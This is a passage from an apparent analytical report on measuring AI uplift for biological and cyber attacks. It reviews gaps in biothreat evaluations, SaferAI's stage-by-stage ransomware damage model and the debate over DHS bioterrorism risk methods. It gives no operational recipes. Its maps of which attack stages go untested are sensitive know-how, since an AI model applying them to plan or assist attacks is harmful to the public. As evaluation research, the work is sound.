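| Formulation | Tacit knowledge | 2 |
| Delivery | Physical and operational | 1 |
| Evasion | Institutional | 0 |

Anterola and colleagues list only Anthropic's expert trials under delivery, and they count those trials as covering everything from ideation to delivery, so no test focuses on delivery itself. They write that formulation and delivery have the highest potential consequences but lack agreed ways to test AI.

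The zero for evasion is slightly too low. Anterola and colleagues count getting past DNA suppliers' checks on orders as evasion, and Anthropic's system card lists a test of that. But none of the seven tests addresses avoiding the police or public-health surveillance.

As with DeepMind's cyber challenges, the apparent cluster of five tests under enhancement depends partly on who assigns the stages. Anterola and colleagues define enhancement as modifying an agent and have no separate stage for production. In Ackerman and colleagues' schema, production is one of the largest categories, and modification is an optional part of it because an attacker may use an agent as it is. Some of the tests that Anterola and colleagues place under enhancement cover practical laboratory problems that could also arise in production.

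Most of the tests call for knowledge, planning or troubleshooting, all of which a model can show in writing. On one widely used test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes that model as "highly capable" across all its biology benchmarks. Far fewer tests involve hands-on work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot study, notes that few public attempts have been made to measure uplift in laboratory work.

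The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework has 1,361 queries, but they test only whether a model can explain a step in an attack, as the quiz in MITRE's OCCULT does for hacking.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovering from failure. This breakdown would complement a list of stages, since an attacker may need all five within a single stage.

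### Why the gaps exist

Some gaps exist because evaluators, for safety, have to use harmless substitutes for an attack or stop at a written plan. OpenAI also left its tasks unlinked and limited the number of participants for safety reasons. It worried that every repetition of the study would teach a new group of people more about biological weapons.

Secrecy causes other gaps, or makes it hard to tell whether they exist. OpenAI published neither its tasks nor its full marking schemes. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the details of their last four categories, which cover everything from weaponization onward. Outsiders therefore know least about the stages where developers' known tests are thinnest, though a developer may have private tests for those stages.

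Cost matters most for studies with human participants. OpenAI listed payment, software and security among its expenses and found little it could cut. Automatically graded questions cost almost nothing to repeat, so developers have a reason to prefer tests of written knowledge even where a safe practical test exists.

None of this fully explains the lack of tests on delivery and evasion, because participants can plan for both on paper and experts can grade the plans, as they already do for acquisition. A more likely reason is that developers have recruited biologists to design their tests, and designing tests for these stages requires people who know how terrorists and police work.

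### The whole-chain objection

In December 2024, a group from the AI developer Cohere, several universities and other organisations argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that evaluators were testing the wrong thing (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). They accepted that a language model might help someone find information and plan, but argued that information is usually an early step and does not remove the physical barriers that Musheno also names. They had found no empirical study of how better information affects the later steps. They recommended "whole-chain risk analysis" and more attention to specialised AI tools for biology.

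Peppin and colleagues reviewed four early studies of language models. Only three compared using a model with ordinary internet use, and they summarise those three as finding no significant increase in risk. This slightly oversimplifies the results. Anthropic reported a minor uplift for Claude 3 but did not make clear whether it was significant, and whether OpenAI's result was significant depended on the correction for multiple comparisons.

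The objection is sound as a criticism of the tests, and OpenAI had said much the same about its own study. OpenAI found dangerous information online more easily than it expected, and inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely than information to be the bottleneck.

Peppin and colleagues also concluded that AI did not pose an immediate biological risk. This is harder to defend, because without tests for the later stages, the size of the barriers at those stages is uncertain. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Lacking these is a high barrier for everyone else, but help with planning or troubleshooting could matter a great deal to someone who already has both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly distinguishes lone attackers, who remain limited by physical work, from organised groups,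 which can pool skills and equipment and so turn better information into a real capability.

Evaluators have since built several kinds of test that go further along the chain. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recommend in *ABC-Bench* that a benchmark's tasks correspond to steps on a path to harm, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete the path. Models use software tools in the benchmark's three tasks. After a correction for refusals, they outperformed the median human expert on all three, although some refused one task entirely. In a physical check with a standard commercial kit, a model's code ran a laboratory robot successfully in all three experiments, with a person passing error messages back to the model. This is some evidence that automation can turn physical work into a software problem, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out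 parts of the path.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study that scored whole plans stage by stage. The team at Amazon, working with several of the people behind the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, collected plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from 527 participants with limited scientific training. In biology, each participant received a fictional attacker, an agent and a target, then planned acquisition, production, weaponization, deployment, and protection and evasion. Technical experts rated the science of each stage, while experts on terrorism and policing rated the chances of carrying it out and of getting caught. This fills part of the gap in evasion, at least for written plans.

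Gupta and colleagues compared three groups of participants. One used an unnamed pre-release model from the start, one had only a search engine, and one wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. The study found material uplift only for radiological attacks. It found none in biology, even though experts rated 19% of the model's instruction as expert-level or better. In the most sceptical set of ratings, the average chance that a model-assisted biological plan would lead to a release was 7%.

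Their rule for material uplift requires improvement on only one measure at one stage, whether or not that stage is a bottleneck. But the improvement must appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans, reach a tenth of the scale, and remain significant after correction for the number of measures. A model that only improved existing plans would fail this test, although a real attacker might find it very useful. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of revised plans but was still judged to give no material uplift. The biology result is therefore better evidence against a large, general benefit than against a narrow one.

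The experts could judge the plans only on paper. Gupta and colleagues call this limitation irreducible because nobody may carry the plans out. Laboratory trials do test physical work, but with harmless tasks rather than an attack.

Smaller trials can be much less informative. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which people had five hours to write a plan using either the new model Beam or its rival Kimi K3. Graders checked 14 points across the stages of the plan. The developer concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. But every participant had a model, so the trial can't show what either adds to a web search. The sample was also small and included an extreme outlier.

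The 2024 conclusion about immediate risk also needs updating for newer models. Anthropic states in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its assessments show Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Peppin and colleagues could fairly ask how much of those assessments involved physical work. Still, a developer has commercial reasons to play down such a finding, and Anthropic published it while trying to widen biologists' access to the model.

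### Why biology has no ATT&CK

A biological equivalent of ATT&CK would let evaluators describe their tests in common terms, and some publications have attempted something similar. MITRE's *Informing Threat Awareness Nexus Artificial Intelligence Biotechnology* (2024) offers an initial framework for assessing misuse and suggests warning signs for the US government to watch. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, maps safeguards to the steps where they apply, much as Lockheed Martin's grid did for the kill chain.

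*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) copies ATT&CK's form most closely, with 10 tactics and 22 techniques. The paper states that no widely adopted matrix yet covers biological threats from AI systems used for science. Its matrix describes how people might misuse such systems and deliberately does not list agents or ways to make weapons. It may help a developer protect an AI research assistant, but it can't show how much of a biological attack a set of tests covers.

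The main obstacle is a lack of cases. Anterola and colleagues put the rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, and the cases on record differ widely in attacker, agent and method. A catalogue based on them would be short, and many entries would rest on a single event. Experts can suggest more entries, but these would be informed guesses, with few incidents to check them against.

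Those guesses come from a small group of specialists. Peppin and colleagues note that Gryphon took part in most of the early studies. Deloitte acquired Gryphon in April 2024 and later graded Anthropic's trial. If the same specialists overlook a route, several evaluations that seem separate may all miss it.

Publishing a detailed catalogue would also be dangerous. An ATT&CK entry usually describes something that attackers already do, so defenders tend to learn more from it than attackers do. A list of biological methods that nobody has used could help attackers more. Software makers can often fix a published flaw within weeks, whereas society may need years to fix a biological weakness. Ackerman and colleagues restricted their ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because they decided it might serve as a "blueprint".

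Because of this caution, outsiders can't check most claims about coverage. A set of tests with one question for each of OpenAI's stages would cover 100% of that list, but at most five of the 27 elements in the other schema if each question addressed one element. Ackerman and colleagues partly solved this problem by publishing the number of tasks and queries in each category while keeping the sensitive content private. Developers could do the same for their own tests, also report how many are written questions and how many involve laboratory work, and let vetted reviewers check the labels.

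## Combining step estimates into cyber risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know its score at each stage of an attack, and also roughly how many more attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do. Murray and colleagues, a group led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, try to estimate these effects. For each of their nine scenarios, they estimate the yearly damage first without AI and then with attackers who have an AI model of a given ability.

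They calculate the damage as a product:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

An "attacker" can be a lone amateur, a gang or a state agency. The factors are multiplied, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero, whereas Anthropic's score for banned accounts adds its components. Keeping the factors separate helps distinguish the ways AI could increase the risk. It might draw in new attackers, let existing ones work faster, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or make each success more harmful to the victim.

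### A baseline without AI

Murray and colleagues publish their scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies as the worked example. The attackers are gangs of about ten people, and the victims have 75 to 250 employees. The figures come from police, government agencies, security companies and news reports, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed them. In the table, "low" and "high" are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

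| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The average ransom across all victims is well below the average among those who pay, because about 70% pay nothing. With a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, the central estimate is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

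Estimating the number of gangs takes a lot of judgement. Murray and colleagues began with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from larger groups. They assumed that a third were ten-person gangs and rounded down to 200. They multiplied that by the share that attack companies of this size (40%), the share that both steal and encrypt data (40%), and the share that get in through software flaws (29%). The result was about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. If the true number were 40, the total risk would be four times as large.

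The estimated number of attempts partly depends on the probability of success. Murray and colleagues estimated 150 attempts from how much work ten people can do, 350 from how many successful attacks such gangs are known to make, and 400 from how much income they need, then settled on 200. The second and third estimates assumed a success rate of about 10% to convert successes into attempts. At the model's own rate of 6.4%, they would have been roughly 550 and 625.

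As a check, they calculated that their numbers imply each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If every affiliate earned at that rate, worldwide payments would be about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. This gives some support to the ransom estimates, but the check doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up four fifths of the estimated damage per attack.

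The expert reviews offer another check. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe testing one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of a model's twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The test was very small, with one reviewer and three planted errors, but it suggests that the reviewer was reading critically.

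### Multiplying the steps

To estimate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues split an attack into ATT&CK tactics and keep only those whose failure would end the attack. For ransomware, they keep 11 of the 14 tactics in the edition they used. They drop Persistence because a fast-moving gang may not need a lasting foothold, and Credential Access because it overlaps with Privilege Escalation. They also drop Defense Evasion because getting caught by defenders already counts as failure at another step.

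Two of the 11 steps, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, have a probability of 100%, because a gang that can't find a target or obtain its tools never makes an attempt. The model accounts for those failures in the number of attempts, so only the other nine steps affect the chance that an attempt succeeds. The last column of the table shows how much that chance would rise if AI made the step in that row certain to succeed and changed nothing else.

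| Tactic | Most likely | Low to high | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 25–90% | × 1.67 |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% | × 2.00 |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 25–90% | × 1.43 |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% | × 1.18 |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 50–80% | × 1.54 |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% | × 1.11 |
| Command and Control | 90% | 80–100% | × 1.11 |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% | × 1.18 |
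| Impact | 80% | 60–90% | × 1.25 |
| **All nine** | **6.4%** | | |

The bottom row follows from the product rule:

*P*(*s*) = ∏ *P*(*sᵢ* | *s*₁, …, *sᵢ*₋₁)

Here *s* is success in the whole attack and *sᵢ* is success at step *i*. The vertical bar means "given that", so each term is the chance of completing a step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. The rule is a basic law of probability and requires no assumptions about attackers, but estimating the terms does.

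Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has four steps with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying these gives a 0.18 probability that the whole attack succeeds. If AI raises one of the 0.5s to 1, the result doubles to 0.36, but if it raises the 0.9 to 1, the result only rises to 0.20. Like the shares of cost in DeepMind's method, this difference is a reason to test the bottlenecks first.

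Small gains across many steps can add up, though. If AI raised each of the nine ransomware probabilities by a tenth of its value, the chance of success would rise from 6.4% to about 15%, a bigger increase than if AI made any single step certain to succeed.

To save experts' time, Murray and colleagues don't ask how AI would change a step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time. Four of the nine steps meet that threshold. Improving any one of them couldn't make attacks succeed much more often, but if AI made all four certain to succeed, attacks would succeed 1.7 times as often, and the model would leave out this increase.

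Some tactics can involve several techniques, and the arithmetic then depends on how the techniques relate. If the attacker needs all of them, the probabilities multiply. If any one is enough and the attacker can try them all, the chance that at least one works is

*P*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A*)*P*(*B*)

for two techniques that succeed or fail independently. If the attacker can try only one, only the chosen technique counts. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of two ways to take out data, where a failed attempt at one would expose the attacker and rule out the other. With an invented success rate of 0.5 for each of two techniques, the three rules give 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5. An analyst who mistook alternatives for requirements could therefore make a step look three times as hard as it is.

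### Steps that succeed or fail together

If two steps each succeed half the time and are independent, the chance of completing both is 0.25. But if the same thing decides both, such as whether the victim has kept its software up to date, they may always succeed or fail together, and the chance of completing both is then 0.5. The product rule still works if the first step's success rate is multiplied by the chance that the second succeeds once the first has, which here is 1, rather than by the second step's overall success rate.

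Murray and colleagues try to avoid this mistake by asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous step, rather than at all the earlier steps. They argue that this doesn't change the total, because an attack fails if any step fails. They are right if an attacker can complete each step only after completing all the earlier ones, since success at the previous step then implies success at the rest. But they also say that the steps need not follow the order of the attack. In that case, their method assumes that once the previous step has succeeded, success or failure at earlier steps doesn't change the chance of the next one.

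The error can be large over a long chain of steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all companies have weak defences and half have strong ones. Each of nine steps succeeds 90% of the time against a weak company and 10% against a strong one, so the average success rate for each step is 50%.

| Method | Estimated success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| Multiply the nine averages | 0.2% |
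| Condition each step on the previous one only | 10% |
| Condition each step on all earlier ones (correct) | 19% |

An attacker who has completed eight steps is almost certainly inside a company with weak security. The second method takes only one earlier success into account, which is weaker evidence of weak security, so its estimate is still only about half the correct value.

SaferAI's numbers are probably not too far off. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe the probabilities as conditional on success in "previous steps", so the experts may have considered the whole attack when estimating each step. Each scenario also specifies the victim's size and general level of security, which limits hidden differences between companies. And because experts estimate every step for the same level of AI ability, the method accounts for one common cause of success across steps, a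 capable model that helps throughout the attack.

Another simplification is that each step either succeeds or fails. An intruder may get in but leave traces that help defenders later. The model counts this as a success and leaves its estimates for the remaining steps unchanged, even though the traces make those steps harder.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. The experts worked only on the ransomware scenario with small companies. They estimated ten factors: six probabilities, the numbers of gangs and attempts, and the two kinds of damage. (The sixth probability, after the five steps below 85%, was the chance that the victim pays.)

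The estimates had to depend on how capable the AI was, as measured by its performance on the two benchmarks that remained after the review of 24. Cybench consists of 40 CTFs, and BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each factor, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty from one of the benchmarks. For each task, they imagined an AI that could solve it and all the easier ones, then estimated the factor for attackers who had that AI. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each. The experts then discussed their reasons with the help of experienced forecasters and made a second round of estimates.

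The benchmarks fit some factors much better than others. BountyBench tasks involve breaking into real software, so they bear fairly directly on Initial Access. But Murray and colleagues also used Cybench to predict whether a victim would pay, partly because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well a gang could encrypt data. They admit that neither benchmark is ideal for this, and many of the experts found it hard to infer success in a negotiation from a puzzle score.

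Using a real model's score also requires assuming that the model solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, but real models are less consistent. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues used was for OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, which found the flaws in five tasks. Those tasks were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their difficulty ranking, which add up to 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones, so an expert who based an estimate on the 14 easiest tasks would have a rather different AI in mind.

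Getting 50 careful estimates from each expert is slow and expensive, so Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce the estimates for the other eight scenarios. The model answered in the roles of five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

They compared the two approaches on the scenario the human experts had worked on. For probabilities, the simulated experts stayed within 6% of the humans on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, their answers were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the gap was wider in the total, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. Agreement on the probabilities is therefore weak support for the simulated totals. The simulated experts also sometimes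 gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, although they were told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

### What the models found

Murray and colleagues report results for two levels of AI: "state of the art", which represents the best scores they had in late 2025, and "saturated", which represents an AI that can solve nearly everything in both benchmarks. At the state-of-the-art level, estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought AI could already help research targets and write convincing emails. Estimated damage was generally higher still at the saturated level.

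The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, where estimated damage fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. Some baseline estimates had a long tail of high values, which raised their average. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more even ranges, so the average could drop even when they expected AI to make little difference. The same flaw could have hidden part of the increase in other scenarios.

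The selection of scenarios left out those in which AI seemed unlikely to matter, and language models supplied the estimates for at least eight of the nine. "Seven of nine" therefore shouldn't be read as the share of cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

The uncertainty within a single scenario is also very large, for example in the simulated experts' estimates of yearly damage from ransomware attacks on small companies.

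| AI level | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art (late 2025) | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely figure nearly doubles between the two levels, but at the first level the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The table therefore gives some support for the direction of change but very little for any particular dollar amount. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

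They also looked at which of the four factors drove the increases. No single factor dominated across the scenarios, although attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. They found no clear sign in the paired scenarios that AI lets ransomware gangs attack larger companies, since the estimated number doing so hardly rose. For critical infrastructure, the estimated number of attackers targeting large facilities rose, but successful attacks on those facilities rose less than successful attacks on small ones.

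### Which steps matter most

Murray and colleagues also rank tactics by how much AI improves them. In their summary, they list Execution, Impact and Initial Access as the leading tactics, but in the results section they add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation without explaining the difference.

The ranking depends on how much each factor grew. If *Bᵢ* is a tactic's probability without AI and *Uᵢ* is its probability with AI, the tactic's share of the change is

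log(*Uᵢ*/*Bᵢ*) ÷ Σ |log(*Uⱼ*/*Bⱼ*)|

Logarithms turn the product of the step estimates into a sum, so that the steps' shares of the overall increase can add up to 100%. For example, if AI raises the estimate for one step from 0.5 to 0.75 and for another from 0.8 to 0.9, and nothing else changes, the first step accounts for 77% of the increase on the log scale and the second for 23%.

Neither list is a reliable guide to which tactics AI helps with most. A tactic that doesn't appear in a scenario gets a share of zero, which favours tactics that appear in many scenarios. Tactics that already succeed at least 85% of the time can't score well either, because nobody estimated how AI would change their chance of success. AI's effect on a tactic also varies by scenario. Initial Access is among the leading tactics in many scenarios, but in some its estimated probability of success falls when attackers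 have AI.

SaferAI also used the human experts' answers for ransomware to examine where attackers would fail. It measured each step's share of the total difficulty as −log *pᵢ* ÷ Σ(−log *pⱼ*), where *pᵢ* is the step's probability of success. Without AI, privilege escalation was a bigger bottleneck than lateral movement. With the AI of late 2025, the order reversed, because the experts expected AI to help more with privilege escalation. This might be a reason for defenders to put more effort into dividing up their networks, so that an intruder with high-level permissions on one machine still can't reach the rest.

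The baseline ordering was close, however. Privilege escalation has a higher most-likely probability than lateral movement, 70% against 65%, which would make it the easier step. It ranks as harder only because its range extends down to 25%. A bell-like curve fitted to its three values has an average of about 62%, just below the figure for lateral movement. With a slightly different guess about the worst case, lateral movement could have been the harder step from the start, and there would have been no reversal to report even if AI had the same effect.

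### Whether the "saturated" case has arrived

The "state of the art" results are out of date. They use Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% score on Cybench and Codex's 12.5% score on BountyBench. Murray and colleagues note that the BountyBench score probably understated the state of the art even then, because the benchmark's public rankings had no results for newer models. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview usually solved AISI's expert-level CTFs.

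Under SaferAI's demanding definition of saturation, the AI has to solve the hardest task that the experts considered from each benchmark, along with all the easier ones. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define "solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. Cybench is very probably saturated, since its puzzles are the same kind as the institute's CTFs. BountyBench is harder to judge from other tests. Its tasks require a model to find flaws in real code without being told where they are, and the 2025 score was far below saturation.

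BountyBench also matters more than Cybench. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply with its tasks, possibly because finding real flaws seemed closer to a real attack. A model that had saturated only Cybench would therefore fall well short of the "saturated" scenario.

Even full saturation wouldn't mean that damage had reached the estimated level, because the calculation assumes that every attacker in a scenario has unrestricted use of the AI and that defences stay the same. Researchers can still check the estimates against real attacks. The methodology paper reports that one ransomware model predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI saturates BountyBench, large enough for companies that track criminals to notice. If AI passes that point and no rise appears, the estimates or the assumptions behind them need revising. The simulated experts expected a much smaller rise,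 from about 215 to 250 attempts per gang a year between the two levels, so the result would also help to show whose judgement was better.

### Asking for the total instead

A simpler alternative would be to describe a new model to cybersecurity experts, including everything known about what it can do, and ask how much damage it would cause in a year. Two benchmark scores leave out much of what evaluators know about a model. And if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, which SaferAI's researchers decided for them.

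The best argument for the direct question is that attackers and defenders react. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses rise, companies will spend more on security, and governments may step in. Developers may also use AI to find and fix flaws before criminals find them. An expert can take all this into account when estimating a total, whereas SaferAI's formula leaves most of it out. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant, and they acknowledge in the methodology paper that the number of attackers doesn't respond to the chance of success, although one would expect it to.

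These reactions by attackers and defenders can outweigh the direct effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds. If nothing else changes, damage doubles. If the higher success rate also attracts twice as many attackers, damage quadruples. If companies then improve their security until the success rate returns to its original level, damage is still double the original because there are twice as many attackers. If some of those attackers then give up, damage falls further. Better estimates of the individual steps wouldn't show which of these outcomes to expect.

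SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to think about, and they cite older studies in which breaking a question into parts produced better estimates. They also worry that experts asked for a total would each imagine a different attack, so that an apparent disagreement about AI might be about what the question meant. With separate estimates for each step, readers can see which one they reject and recalculate the result, and defenders can see which step to strengthen.

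The methodology paper acknowledges that a detailed model "will inevitably miss some real-world possibilities", whereas experts who estimate a broad outcome can draw on knowledge of many possible routes. Experts may also picture different methods at different steps, so their combined answers might describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

Step estimates help a company decide which part of an attack to guard against, while a regulator who wants to know whether damage will exceed some limit needs an estimate of the total. For that total, the missing reactions probably matter more than further careful estimates for Lateral Movement. SaferAI hopes to use both approaches and compare the direct estimates with the detailed ones, but the time and pay that experts require have so far prevented this. If the two sets of estimates differed widely, researchers could look for what the formula had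 missed.

### Berkeley's network for phishing

In January 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity proposed a related method in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Thresholds are the points at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The paper finds that most developers define theirs by what a model can do, and that many such thresholds have little connection to specific threats or to evidence. The team wants thresholds to be quantitative, so that a developer can tell when a model is approaching one.

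Both groups use Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of variables in which arrows show what influences what, together with a probability for each variable given the ones that point to it. When new evidence changes one variable, the probabilities of the others change too. In SaferAI's simple networks, a benchmark score influences each factor, and the factors are multiplied to give the damage. Murray and colleagues concede that theirs can't answer every question a full network could, such as how likely one tactic is to succeed if another has.

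The Berkeley team puts more emphasis on combining different kinds of evidence, including benchmarks, attempts by specialists to make a model misbehave, and information about real threats. Its case study is phishing, which is a useful choice because amateur phishing showed the largest increase in SaferAI's results at the 2025 level, but SaferAI had only tests of technical skill to base that estimate on. The case study considers how AI affects the realism and number of messages, the choice of targets and the infrastructure behind a campaign. It also looks at AI tools that defend against phishing, while SaferAI's models leave out improvements in defence.

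The Berkeley team uses the case study to show how such a network could work and doesn't propose a single definitive threshold, so the case study can't confirm or contradict SaferAI's figure for phishing.

A network with more connections could include some of the reactions that SaferAI omits, but it would require more probability estimates. A yes-or-no variable that depends on one other yes-or-no variable needs two probabilities, one for each state of the other variable, and one that depends on five needs 32. SaferAI's nine experts each had to make 50 estimates for a model in which every factor depended on just one benchmark.

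## Estimating bioterrorism risk stage by stage

The US government faced a much larger version of this problem when it tried to estimate the risk of bioterrorism. A 2004 presidential directive called for an assessment of biological threats every two years, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced the first one in 2006. The DHS model divided an attack into 17 stages and needed thousands of probabilities for each of 28 biological agents.

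### The event tree of 2006

The model was an event tree, a diagram that starts at a single point and branches wherever events could go more than one way. DHS took the method from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. Some branches represented attackers' choices, such as the target, and others represented events that might stop them, such as discovery by the authorities. Each route through the tree was one scenario. DHS multiplied the probabilities along the route, using the same product rule as SaferAI, and combined the result with an estimate of the deaths.

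A chapter of an outside review, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, explains that the tree for one agent could in theory have 350 million routes. Many ended early because the attacker failed or got caught, so the largest tree had 192,928 scenarios. For each split, experts gave a spread of possible probabilities instead of a single figure. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the software drew random values from these spreads, solved the whole tree, and repeated this 500 times to get an average and a range.

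DHS then divided all the results by a constant, so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1, and left the constant out of its report. Readers could see that one agent posed twice the risk of another, but not whether its risk was ten deaths a year or ten thousand. The reviewers guessed that DHS had wanted to soften some stark figures.

### "A Call for Change"

A committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, published the review in 2008 as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*. The committee found mathematical errors and much needless complexity. For example, an expert torn evenly between a probability of 20% and one of 60% could simply say 40%, because the average result would be the same. The model of how diseases spread also required data that didn't exist. The committee advised DHS not to base decisions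 on the assessment until it had fixed these problems.

The committee's central objection was that DHS had treated attackers' choices as chance events with probabilities that experts could supply in advance. This would have been a problem even if the tree's arithmetic had been correct. Unlike a storm, a terrorist may look for the weakest point in a defence. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against one agent, an attacker who hears of it can pick another. A model with a fixed probability for each agent would then overstate the vaccine's benefit, because it would count attacks as prevented when the attacker had only switched agents. The committee concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

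In National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the review, the committee offers three replacements: a decision tree drawn from the terrorist's point of view, a game-theory model, and an optimisation in three moves. In the optimisation, the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees the investments and chooses the most damaging attack still available, and the defender limits the damage with whatever is already in place. The defender looks for the investments that solve

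min over *d* of max over *a* of min over *m* of (*D*(*d*, *a*) − *M*(*d*, *a*, *m*))

Here *d* is the defence plan, *a* the attack and *m* the response. *D* is the expected damage before the response, and *M* is how much the response reduces it.

The committee calls this approach very conservative because the defender prepares for the worst attack within the attacker's means. It also assumes that the attacker wants to maximise the same harm that the defender wants to minimise. If the attacker has some other aim, the defender does better than the model predicts.

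This approach suits a government deciding which defences to buy, but it doesn't show how often attacks will happen. The committee advised DHS to delete the stage that estimated the frequency of attacks. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't leave out frequency, because AI might change the number of people who attempt an attack.

DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates.

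### The argument over fixed probabilities

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the older approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They proposed a useful first indicator of risk, expected consequences, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. They argued that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between a terrorist and a flood. On this view, not knowing what an attacker will choose is a reason to state a probability. In an earlier reply to critics, *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk* (2009), Ezell and von Winterfeldt pointed out that governments and businesses had used such methods for more than 30 years in areas including industrial safety and medicine.

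Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with invented cases. In one, the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. An attacker who avoids the top two because they are well defended, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, will pick the third. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker used it to choose. If the attacker instead copied the defender's top choice, that prediction would be correct even if the ranking were random.

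Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. Suppose plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and a successful attack with either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. If the attacker picks the plan with the better odds, the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Concentrating on B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defences saves 576,000. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, as well as on what the defender knows about the two plans.

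Past success rates can mislead in a similar way, as another of their cases shows.

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker do better with type B, but type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row, only because elite attackers have favoured it. A defender who has only that row will guard against A, which could push attackers towards B and roughly double their success rate.

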